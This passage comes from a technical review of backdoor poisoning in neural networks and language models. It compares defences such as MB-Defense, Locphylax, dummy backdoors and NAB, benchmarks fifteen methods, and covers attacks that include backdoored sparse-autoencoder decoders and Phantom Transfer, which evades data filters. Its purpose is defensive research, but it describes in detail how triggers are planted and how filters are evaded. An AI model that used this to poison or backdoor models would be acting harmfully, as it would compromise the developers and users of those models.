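Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings and made up 47.0% of the features overall. In all 27 clean-label settings, mixed features were the largest group, at 45.9%, and interaction features fell to 20.8%. A dirty-label backdoor seems to rely largely on features that serve no other purpose. A clean-label backdoor strengthens features that the model also uses for ordinary work, perhaps because the poisoned examples belong to the target class and the model can build on what it has already learned about that class. The sorting rule labels a feature "mixed" if it fails the tests for the other three groups, so the mixed group may include several different kinds of feature.

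To check that the features cause the backdoor, Zeng and colleagues reset the suspicious ones to reference values while the finished model was running. They chose the features by comparing activations on the inputs to be protected with those on a small clean set, without using the trigger or the target. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the ASR never exceeded 15.4%. With only the public pretrained model as the reference, it was mostly below 10% on news stories and film reviews but reached 28.2% on the safety dataset. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because each is the lowest ASR found among settings that preserved accuracy, and a real defender could not measure the ASR to choose the best setting.

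#### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies find that a limited set of SAE features controls a backdoor, and that changing those features weakens it. They also agree that a backdoor is hard to remove when it overlaps with ordinary behaviour or features. The refusal backdoors that resisted CAFT overlap with ordinary safety behaviour, much as clean-label backdoors overlap with ordinary features of the target class.

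Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck, so a single set of features can protect against unseen attacks, whereas Zeng and colleagues argue that the fragmentation is structural and that no single fixed assumption is likely to cover both types of attack. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. Mahmoud and colleagues' fine-tuned backdoors are all dirty-label, meaning that they pair the trigger with a changed answer. Their five features may be a common route for such attacks and still miss clean-label ones, on which they did not test CAFT. Zeng and colleagues count types of feature and do not report whether the same individual features recur across backdoors. They also work mainly with classification-style tasks, so their results may not carry over to open-ended answers.

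The four conditions also show a weakness in how Mahmoud and colleagues selected the five shared features. They ranked features by the difference in activation between the poisoned and the clean model on triggered prompts. The weight-modified example in the table above would score 9.8 − 2.8 = 7.0 on that measure, although the trigger changes its activation in the poisoned model by only 0.3. Some of the shared features could therefore reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the backdoor. The steering experiments make this less likely for features such as F33881, which stopped backdoors other than those it was identified from. Using a model fine-tuned on clean data as the reference would have tested this directly.

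### Backdoors in the autoencoder itself

Mahmoud and colleagues downloaded their SAEs from public repositories, as most researchers do. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an SAE can carry a backdoor of its own. Without changing the language model or the SAE's encoder, they retrained the decoder so that the model would add a harmless line of code, which prints "Hello World", to the programs it wrote. A second version was designed to add the line only when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year. The attack worked at high rates on three language models.

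A defender who checks which features activate would see nothing wrong, because the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) encoder is unchanged and produces the same features for the same representation. The harm occurs when the SAE runs inside the model and its reconstruction replaces the original representation. Several standard measures of SAE quality also changed little.

The defences in this section are exposed to different degrees. Zeng and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after they reset the suspicious features, so the new representation is

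$$r'=r+W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z'-z),$$

where z and z′ are the features before and after the reset. A malicious decoder can act only through the features that the defender changes, which leaves it much less room than in the attack by Ahlers and colleagues. CAFT doesn't run the SAE in the finished model at all. But it takes its five directions from the decoder, and an attacker who had altered those columns could make the defender project out harmless directions while the backdoor formed along the real ones.

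## Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Mahmoud and colleagues planted practice backdoors in copies of a model to find the features that CAFT then removes. Other defenders plant a backdoor in the model they mean to keep. Because they choose its trigger and target, they can test this backdoor, change its output or train it away. They hope the attacker's backdoor will change along with it, and they don't need to find the attacker's trigger.

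An early version for image classifiers leaves both backdoors in the finished model, where the defender's overrides the attacker's. The versions for language models try to remove both. MB-Defense starts during training on poisoned data, Locphylax repairs a model that already contains a backdoor, and the dummy-backdoor method has a version for each situation.

### A stamp that overrides the trigger

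In 2023, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, introduced the non-adversarial backdoor (NAB). The defender changes the training data in three steps and then trains in the ordinary way:

1. Pick out the 5% of training images that look most suspicious, using an existing detector such as SPECTRE or the low-loss test from ABL.
2. Guess the true label of each of these images. One way is to train a classifier on a small set of verified images. Another is to train a network without labels and assign each image to the class whose average representation is nearest.
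3. If the guess differs from the label in the dataset, stamp the image with a black square of 2 × 2 pixels in the top left corner and replace its label with the guess.

In the digit example, the defender stamps a detected 1 that has the bright pixel and the label 5, and changes its label to 1. The detector misses other poisoned 1s, which keep the label 5. The network can fit both groups by learning that the bright pixel means 5 unless the stamp is also present. At test time the defender stamps every input, so the exception always applies. In saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction, the stamp had a lot of weight on triggered images and much less on clean ones.

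Across five attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, NAB lowered the average ASR from 99.45% to 0.52% and clean accuracy from 94.02% to 92.44%. In the same test, ABL reached an ASR of 2.67% and a clean accuracy of 90.04%. The guessed labels don't need to be very accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet only 39–47% were right, yet the ASR averaged 0.87%, because the network learns even from a wrong guess that a stamped, triggered image is not in the target class.

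Wrong guesses do affect what the network predicts instead of the attacker's target. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 73% of triggered images correctly, compared with 87% for ABL. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest running each input twice, with and without the stamp, and rejecting it if the two predictions differ. With this filter, the network either rejected or correctly classified 99.39% of triggered images, and it rejected 3.39% of clean ones.

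The defender has to stamp enough images to suppress the backdoor. With BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, selecting only 1% of the data as suspicious left an ASR of 61.96%. Selecting 5% kept the ASR at or below 1.29% for poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. In clean-label attacks, the poisoned images already have correct labels. NAB stamps an image only when its guessed label differs from the existing one, so it can only use the images whose labels it guesses wrongly.

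The attacker's backdoor remains in the network, and the filter depends on it, so anyone who runs the model without the stamp is still exposed. Liu and colleagues also tried "backdoor vaccination", planting their own BadNets backdoor and defending against it with NAB. This also partly weakened Blend and WaNet attacks, although they tested it only with a known target class. The defences for language models depend on this kind of transfer.

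### MB-Defense

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* presents MB-Defense, a method for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a raw language model to follow instructions. In the first stage, defensive poisoning, the defender makes up four short triggers ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt") and pairs each with a string of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". Examples containing each trigger replace 1% of the training data. The model then trains on all the data, including the attacker's examples, with the ordinary loss. This is meant to make the model treat all the triggers as one kind of signal.

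In the second stage, neutralisation, the defender fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. For each instruction x with its proper answer y, the defender also makes copies x_d that contain one of the four triggers, and pairs each copy with the matching random words y_d. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda R\big],\qquad R=\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d|x_d)}\right).$$

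Here π_θ(y|x_d) is the probability that the model gives the proper answer despite the trigger, and π_θ(y_d|x_d) is the probability that it gives the random words. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy term keeps the model good at following ordinary instructions, and R rewards it for preferring the proper answer when the input contains a trigger. The weight λ is 0.1.

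The printed formula probably lacks a logarithm. If the model strongly prefers the random words after the first stage, the ratio inside σ, ρ, might be 0.001. As printed, R would then push log ρ upwards with a strength of ρ(1 − σ(ρ)), or about 0.0005, so it would do almost nothing where the backdoor is strongest. If σ took log ρ instead, as in the usual methods for training on preferred and rejected answers, the strength would be 1/(1 + ρ), or about 0.999. The method works in the experiments, so the code probably uses the logarithm.

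The tests of MB-Defense used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, with 20% of it poisoned. Each of the eight attacks paired one of four triggers (a rare token, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o) with one of two behaviours (insulting the user or refusing for no reason). Across these attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate after MB-Defense was at most 3.7%. The phrase "As my personal assistant," which a user might type by accident, worked as a trigger 84–89% of the time without a defence and at most 1.4% with MB-Defense.

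The loss of accuracy varied. GPT-4o judged 90.4% of answers correct for a Qwen3-8B model tuned on clean data, and 76.6–88.9% after MB-Defense. This model's accuracy figures for the insulting and refusing backdoors are identical in three of four cases, which may be a copying error.

#### How far the triggers merge

To check whether the triggers merge, the researchers took Llama2-7B after the first stage and measured how each trigger moved the last-layer representation of an instruction. They found the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger moved it, then projected the defender's movement onto them. The projection was 0.296 times as long as the full movement for insults and 0.378 times as long for refusals, compared with at most about 0.001 for random directions. These ratios correspond to roughly 9% and 14% of the movement's squared length, so the two triggers' effects partly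 overlap.

Harmless text offers a better comparison than random directions. Replacing the rare-token trigger with the meaningless string "zxfv" gave an overlap of 0.465 for insults, compared with 0.426 for the defender's triggers. For the fixed sentence, harmless text and the defender's triggers also gave similar overlaps. Much of the overlap for inserted triggers may therefore come from the presence of an odd string. For the two rewriting triggers, the defender's triggers overlapped more with the attacker's than a harmless paraphrase did, most clearly for refusals.

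The number of defensive triggers matters a great deal. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the insulting backdoor on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | 1 defensive trigger | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.9 |
| Sentence structure | 43.6 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| Fixed sentence | 95.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o style | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.5 |

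With six triggers, the defence made the rare-token attack about ten times as successful as it was without the defence. The researchers suggest that too many triggers teach the model that anything unusual in the input calls for a special response. A defender can't measure the attack success rate and so would have trouble noticing the increase.

The defence's success also depends on the planted behaviour. When the researchers used ordinary sentences such as "Close the door before the storm gets in" instead of random words, the ASR on Llama2-7B stayed between 11% and 80%, and accuracy fell to 16–39%. They argue that ordinary sentences share features with normal answers, so training them away damages both. Cutting the defensive poison from 1% to 0.1% per trigger also made the defence fail, leaving the sentence-structure attack with an ASR of 83.0%.

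### Locphylax

Lin and colleagues start from a model that somebody else has already backdoored. The defender has some clean data but knows neither the trigger nor the target. Their method, Locphylax, first plants two backdoors in the model. In the main example, the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" both lead to the answer "What can I say". The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{inj}}+\alpha\sum_{k\in\{1,2\}}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert_2^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

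L_inj is the ordinary loss on clean examples and on both sets of triggered examples. I_k is the set of examples with trigger k, h_i is the final-layer representation of example i, μ_k is the average representation for trigger k, and k′ is the other trigger. The added cluster term pulls the two triggered groups into one tight cluster. Its weight α is a power of ten that brings it to a size similar to L_inj. If L_inj starts at 2 and the cluster term at 500, α is 0.01.

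This loss doesn't include the attacker's examples, because the defender doesn't have them. To test whether the attacker's backdoor still joins the cluster, the researchers used a Qwen2.5-7B model in which the phrase "Current year 2024" made the answer begin with "Aha". They plotted the representations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. At layer 17 the different triggers formed a complicated pattern, but in the final layer they gathered in one region, away from the clean inputs.

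The t-SNE map is weak evidence by itself, because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups and Lin and colleagues give no distances in the original space. The final layer also determines the next word, and after the planting the attacker's trigger also produces "What can I say", so its representation in that layer should resemble those of the defender's triggers. The overwriting is more informative, because training never paired the attacker's trigger with that answer.

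A second experiment gives better evidence that the backdoors merge. An attention head is a part of a layer that selects which earlier words to draw on. The researchers disabled one head at a time by making it attend evenly to all words, and measured how much the ASR fell. Before the planting, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18, where disabling one head lowered the ASR by about 40% on average. Afterwards it depended on layer 4, as the defender's backdoors did, and disabling one head there lowered the ASR by about 94%. In another backdoored model, the important layers changed from 5 and 11 to 4 and 7.

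Recovery fine-tuning then retrains the model to answer normally:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{trigger}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big],$$

where x′ is an input with one of the defender's triggers and y is its correct answer. If the attacker's trigger now works through the same heads, this should correct it too.

The reported ASR of 4.41% is the mean over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on SST-2 film reviews with a word, a phrase and a long passage as triggers. Without a defence, the averages were 95–99%. Fine-Mixing, which blends the suspect weights with those of a clean model, reduced the average to about 19%. Clean accuracy rose in five of the nine cases and fell by at most 0.47 points in the other four, which fits the claim that it stays within 0.5% of the original.

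In these tests the attacker's backdoor only added the word "Aha". Locphylax also worked on jailbreak backdoors that attackers planted through human-feedback training, and on backdoors written directly into the weights, with an ASR of at most 8.25%. It did worse against a sentence-structure trigger on harmful requests, where the ASR was 23.07%. The defender's triggers are inserted phrases, so a backdoor that responds to grammar may merge less completely with the defender's backdoor.

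### Dummy backdoors

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* plants a "dummy backdoor" with the same purpose as the attacker's, then trains the model to ignore the dummy's trigger to try to remove both. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger but must know what the attacker wants, for example to unlock harmful answers. The defender plants the dummy with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and have harmful answers, along with untriggered requests that are refused. They then fine-tune the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic" and are refused. The training-time version mixes the dummy examples into the suspect data, while the repair version adds the dummy to a model the defender has received.

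The case for this method rests on the activation change that a trigger t causes at layer ℓ, averaged over prompts x:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big),$$

where g(x, t) is the prompt with the trigger. For two jailbreak backdoors of the same type, such as Biblical and Shakespearean style, the cosine similarity of these changes was 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different types it was 0.6–0.8. The SAE features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoors could explain this.

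Similar outputs could also explain the resemblance between the two backdoors, so the researchers added a third way to get harmful answers, an adversarial suffix found by a search procedure that doesn't change the model. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix.

On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attacker's ASR fell from 52–90% to at most 3.03% with the training-time version, and was at most 7.07% with the repair version. Each figure comes from one run on 99 prompts, so a difference of three percentage points is about three prompts. The table compares the repair version on Llama-3.1-8B with fine-tuning on refusals alone.

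| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Refusals alone | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

Refusal training alone clearly doesn't account for the result, but the experiments do not include a model that learns to refuse requests with "BadMagic" without first learning the dummy backdoor. That control matters because, before the defender had planted anything, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor gave harmful answers to 33.33% of requests with "BadMagic", compared with 5.05% without it. The attacker's backdoor apparently responded to odd strings in general, so training refusals on any odd string might have weakened it.

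The method also worked on a backdoor that didn't involve refusals. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the backdoor reduced Llama's accuracy on triggered problems to 2.0%. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor with the same aim raised it to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% on ordinary problems.

The transfer depended on that common aim. When the dummy made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid" and the attacker's backdoor made it give harmful answers, removing the dummy worked but was less effective against the attacker's backdoor. The attacker's ASR fell only from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen, and stayed at about 83% on Mistral.

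This result is hard to reconcile with MB-Defense and Locphylax, which plant random words or "What can I say" and still remove jailbreak or insulting backdoors. One difference is that their planted behaviour replaces the whole answer, while the insult only precedes it, so a model could easily keep both rules. MB-Defense also plants far more examples. None of the three papers compares its method with the other two, so the reason is unclear.

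### Removing one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this transfer directly. They planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words, together in models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1% of the documents contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation.

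On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, with ASRs that stayed near 100% on average unless the researchers removed a backdoor of that class. Training on the same text without any triggers had no effect on the ASRs, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer.

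Transfer also occurred between backdoors learned at different stages of training. The Gaperon models acquired their French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the two language backdoors, and removing either language backdoor weakened the lower-case one.

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each attention head and each feed-forward block moved during a removal, on text containing the trigger of backdoor b. If d_b lists these distances for the removal of b itself, and d_b′ lists them for the removal of another backdoor b′, the cross activation shift distance is

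$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\lVert d_{b'}-d_b\rVert_1.$$

Suppose a model had three such components, and removing French moved them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If removing German moved them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance would be 0.2. If removing "BOB" moved only the third, by 0.3, the distance would be 0.8. The remaining ASR correlated strongly with this distance, with rank correlations of 0.88–0.95 on the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 on Gaperon. ASR tended to drop sharply once the distance fell below a threshold.

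The measure records how much each component moves but not in which direction, so the distance between two removals could be zero even if they change the model differently. Computing it also requires a successful removal of backdoor b, so a defender cannot use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

All eight triggers were groups of three strange words, and the models may have learned to ignore any such group. In a test on two backdoors, the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. The researchers propose planting and then removing backdoors as a defence, but they tested transfer only among backdoors they had planted themselves.

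### What is left of the defender's backdoor

If a planted backdoor survived the attempt to remove it, other people could exploit it, especially if the defender had copied the trigger from a published paper. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports that the defender's own trigger, "BadMagic", worked on 72–84% of harmful requests after planting. It worked on at most 1.01% after the training-time version of the defence and at most 3.03% after the repair version, close to the rates for requests with no trigger.

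Neither *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* nor Lin and colleagues report such figures for their planted triggers. Attention measurements in the first paper suggest that models treated with MB-Defense still single out the attacker's trigger, although they no longer give the attacker's response. The average attention weight on the rare token "cf" was 0.28 in Llama2-7B and 0.43 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.37 and 0.48 without a defence.

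## How the defences fare on other data, other models and informed attackers

Developers have tested most of these defences on small photographs or short texts, using attacks and networks they chose themselves. Results can differ greatly when others run the same defences on a harder dataset or another kind of network.

### What the published tests cover

Abad and colleagues reviewed the defence evaluations in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% included tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

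Most papers covered about three datasets, one to three types of network and at most five attacks. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and few papers included clean-label ones. About 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The defence's developers sometimes designed the adaptive attack themselves, as with CBD and HARVEY. Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

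### Fifteen defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves, including spectral signatures, ABL, CBD and Trap and Replace. They used three datasets, MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

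The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a single computed pattern that works on any image. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and each defence also ran on clean data. The researchers kept the default settings in each developer's code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

Each cell in the table gives the average ASR and then the average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent. Without a defence, the four networks averaged 79.9% accuracy when the data was clean, and the average ASR across networks and attacks was about 74%.

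| Defence | No poison (accuracy) | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 41.4 / 53.6 | 63.5 / 57.9 | 79.6 / 55.0 | 95.3 / 46.5 |
| CBD | 44.1 | 30.4 / 48.0 | 46.0 / 59.9 | 13.2 / 46.4 | 37.8 / 40.6 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 26.7 / 55.2 | 18.1 / 55.2 | 17.9 / 53.3 | 17.5 / 48.4 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 8.3 / 12.6 | 22.7 / 12.3 | 47.5 / 12.2 | 68.3 / 9.1 |

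Under ABL, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% with no poison to 70.0% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 17.9% at 20%.

The poisoning rates partly explain why spectral signatures failed. One class of CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, or 1% of the data. An attacker who poisons 5% of the dataset and gives all those images one label adds 2,500 poisoned images to the 500 real ones. The method relies on poisoned images being a small minority of their class, but here they are the large majority. On ImageNet-1K, one class is about 0.1% of the data, so even the lowest rate puts about five poisoned images in the target class for every real one.

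All four defences explained earlier did worse on ImageNet-1K. The undefended networks averaged about 69% accuracy on clean data.

| Defence | No poison (accuracy) | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.1 | 83.5 / 14.0 | 84.6 / 16.0 | 97.7 / 15.5 | – |
| ABL | 69.7 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 33.3 / 0.1 | 100 / 0.1 |
| CBD | 31.2 | 20.2 / 32.3 | 27.8 / 32.7 | 58.9 / 30.5 | 1.3 / 30.0 |
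| Trap and Replace | 14.7 | 1.6 / 14.5 | 2.9 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 14.4 | 11.7 / 12.4 |
| Metasift | 70.9 | 0.1 / 71.0 | 0.2 / 70.8 | 0.5 / 71.1 | 1.4 / 70.8 |

A network that gives every image the same label is 0.1% accurate on 1,000 classes. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise, so ABL's ASR figures in this table don't show whether it removed the backdoors. The unlearning stage probably destroyed the networks. It raises the loss on the isolated images, and that loss has no upper limit, so a learning rate that suits CIFAR-10 can ruin a network trained on other data.

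ABL's accuracy figure for clean data is suspicious. The method should isolate and unlearn 1% of the training data whether or not the dataset contains poison. The gap between 69.7% accuracy with no poison and 0.2% with 0.5% poison is hard to explain unless the clean runs skipped the unlearning stage.

#### Why Metasift held up on ImageNet-1K

Before training begins, Metasift selects a subset of the data that is likely to be clean. It was the only method that kept ASR low and accuracy high on ImageNet-1K, where its accuracy was about 66% to 80% depending on the network. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to about 12%. Abad and colleagues do not explain why it succeeded on ImageNet-1K.

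Pretraining may be the reason. The undefended vision transformer reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far more than such a network normally reaches when trained on only 50,000 images, so the networks probably started from pretrained weights. If those weights came from training on ImageNet, a network could keep its accuracy on ImageNet-1K after training on only a small selected subset, but it would have to learn CIFAR-100 from such a subset. In that case, the result depends more on a clean starting model than on Metasift's ability to find poison.

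#### Vision transformers and Narcissus

Trap and Replace worked well on CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-121, where the ASR was about 7% and accuracy was about 63%. With the vision transformer, accuracy stayed fairly high but the ASR was about 51%. The method is sensitive to the size of the replaceable head, and a head size chosen for a convolutional network may not suit a transformer. On MNIST, many defences that preserved the accuracy of the three convolutional networks considerably lowered the transformer's accuracy.

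Narcissus, the clean-label attack, worked only on CIFAR-100. Without a defence, its ASR there was 61–84% on the convolutional networks and 47% on the transformer, compared with below 2% on MNIST and ImageNet-1K. A clean-label attack on ImageNet-1K can poison at most one class, or 0.1% of the data. This limit can't fully explain the failure on ImageNet-1K, because half that rate was enough in the developers' own test on Tiny-ImageNet. An attack's published strength, like a defence's, may not carry over to another setting.

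Against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 22% with 53% accuracy. Metasift lowered the ASR further, but its accuracy was below 10%. Spectral signatures often preserved accuracy but left the ASR high.

#### How much weight these tests can bear

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. A defender who doesn't know the attack could tune a defence for accuracy but not for the ASR. Chance also affects the results. When the researchers repeated one BadNets attack ten times on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most methods, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. The averages also leave out runs that crashed or timed out.

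The tests did not include DBD, ASD or HARVEY. HARVEY had the best results of the defences that isolate poison during training, but its developers tested it on nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet.

### The price in time, accuracy and trusted data

Three of the 15 defences did not always finish within 10 hours. One was PDB, which, like NAB, plants the defender's own backdoor. Some runs on ImageNet-1K failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

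Defences that train an auxiliary model inevitably add computing time. HARVEY nearly doubles the training time, and even that would be a major expense for a large language model.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested CROW on language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. CROW changes fine-tuning so that a model's layers behave consistently when disturbed. It raised the total time for one fine-tuning and evaluation run from 4.68 to 9.15 minutes. Across five attacks and four models, it reduced the average ASR only from 74.6% to 68.6%, and on Qwen-2.5-7B the ASR rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

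CROW had done much better in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, where it left an ASR of 10–16% for dirty-label attacks. But most of the earlier tests used news stories and film reviews with fixed labels, while Halloran and Bhatt's backdoors unlocked harmful answers. Halloran and Bhatt were also promoting a competing method, in which a second language model rewrites every training example before fine-tuning. That method left an average ASR of 30.7% and took 6.48 minutes.

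Defenders usually have no evidence of poisoning, so any loss of accuracy on clean data affects them every time they use a defence. On CIFAR-100, CBD lowered clean-data accuracy by about 36 percentage points, Trap and Replace by 25 and spectral signatures by 11. On ImageNet-1K, CBD lowered it by about 38 points. CBD's developers had reported losses of about one point or less on easier datasets.

Many defences also need trusted data. Trap and Replace uses 5–10% of the training set, which for a corpus of 10 million documents would mean checking at least 500,000. CROW also needs clean reference examples. Abad and colleagues found that defences most often require auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. They call for methods that need neither auxiliary models nor clean training examples.

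### When almost none of the data is poisoned

The lowest poisoning rate in these tests, 0.5%, is very high for a language model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents whatever the size of the training set. In a corpus of 10 million documents, that is 0.0025%, which is 200 times lower.

ABL isolates 1% of its training data, which in this corpus would be 100,000 documents. Even if that set contained all the poison, 99,750 of its documents (99.75%) would be clean. The consequences depend on what the defender does with them:

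- **Discarding them** costs little. The model loses 1% of its training data, although the loss could matter if it fell mainly on one kind of text. Documents with a low loss are likely to be repetitive, such as licences and standard forms.
- **Unlearning them** is much riskier. ABL raises the average loss over the isolated set, so the 250 poisoned documents would supply only 0.25% of that average, and the rest would push the model away from ordinary text. In the CIFAR-10 test with BadNets, every isolated image was poisoned.

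The defender could isolate fewer documents, but would then need a much more accurate test. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, a test that caught all 250 poisoned ones could wrongly flag only 250 clean ones, or about one in 40,000. The defender doesn't have to find every poisoned document, though. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 150 of the 250 might be enough to prevent that backdoor.

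Spectral methods have the same difficulty. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved requires a shift of about 7.7 standard deviations when 10% of a class is poisoned. If the whole corpus counts as one class, the poisoned share ε is 0.000025 and the required shift is √(6/ε), or about 490. A shift of 5 standard deviations, which was easy to detect when 10% of the class was poisoned, would raise the variance in its direction by less than 0.1%, and the top singular vector would point in a different direction.

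HARVEY chooses its final split by a threshold instead of a fixed share, but it first marks half of the data as suspect. In this corpus the suspect half would contain one poisoned document in 20,000, compared with one in five in the CIFAR-10 tests. A reference model trained on that half would learn mostly ordinary language. The methods that track the loss also rely on repeated passes through the data, whereas a large language model is usually trained on most documents only once during pretraining. A defender would have to notice that the loss on later poisoned documents was unusually low because the model had already trained on earlier ones.

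### Phantom Transfer

Some poisoned data has no conspicuous examples to isolate. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example, a model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a copy of the same model trained on them comes to prefer owls.

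Draganov and colleagues had a "teacher" model answer ordinary instructions concisely while holding a favourable view of some target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that referred to the target, first with a list of patterns and then with a language model as judge. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. Models trained on them still became much more likely to name the target when asked for a favourite, without any trigger and even when they came from a different family than the teacher.

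The attack survived 11 data-level defences, one of which was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some of the others used information that no real defender would have. One used a judge that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and another used a classifier trained on the actual poison. None of the filters that used word frequencies or a judge removed more than 6% of the poisoned examples.

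The table shows the percentage of answers in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after fine-tuning on the filtered data. Each figure is based on about 50 questions.

| Target | Random removal of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Classifier trained on the poison | Rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 56 | 72 | 56 | 34 | 32 |
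| Reagan | 78 | 64 | 78 | 82 | 56 | 24 |
| Stalin | 59 | 49 | 65 | 57 | 0 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 52 |

The paper describes the effect of rewriting as marginal, but for three of the four targets it halved the attack's success or better.

The results for activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE are weaker evidence than they look. These methods normally use the representations of a model that has trained on the poisoned data and learned the attack, but here they used those of a separate, general-purpose sentence-embedding model. The main datasets were also entirely poisoned, so they contained no unusual minority for these methods to detect.

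The attack is limited because it needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. An attacker with 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million would probably achieve nothing this way. The more plausible danger is a fine-tuning dataset that comes largely from one compromised model.

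Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which half of the data was clean. Models trained on it favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Ronald Reagan. Neither the strongest judge nor the rewriting stopped this behaviour.

#### Later work on detection and prevention

They recommend supplementing data filtering with audits after training and methods that examine the model's internals. They suggest comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and tracking where data came from.

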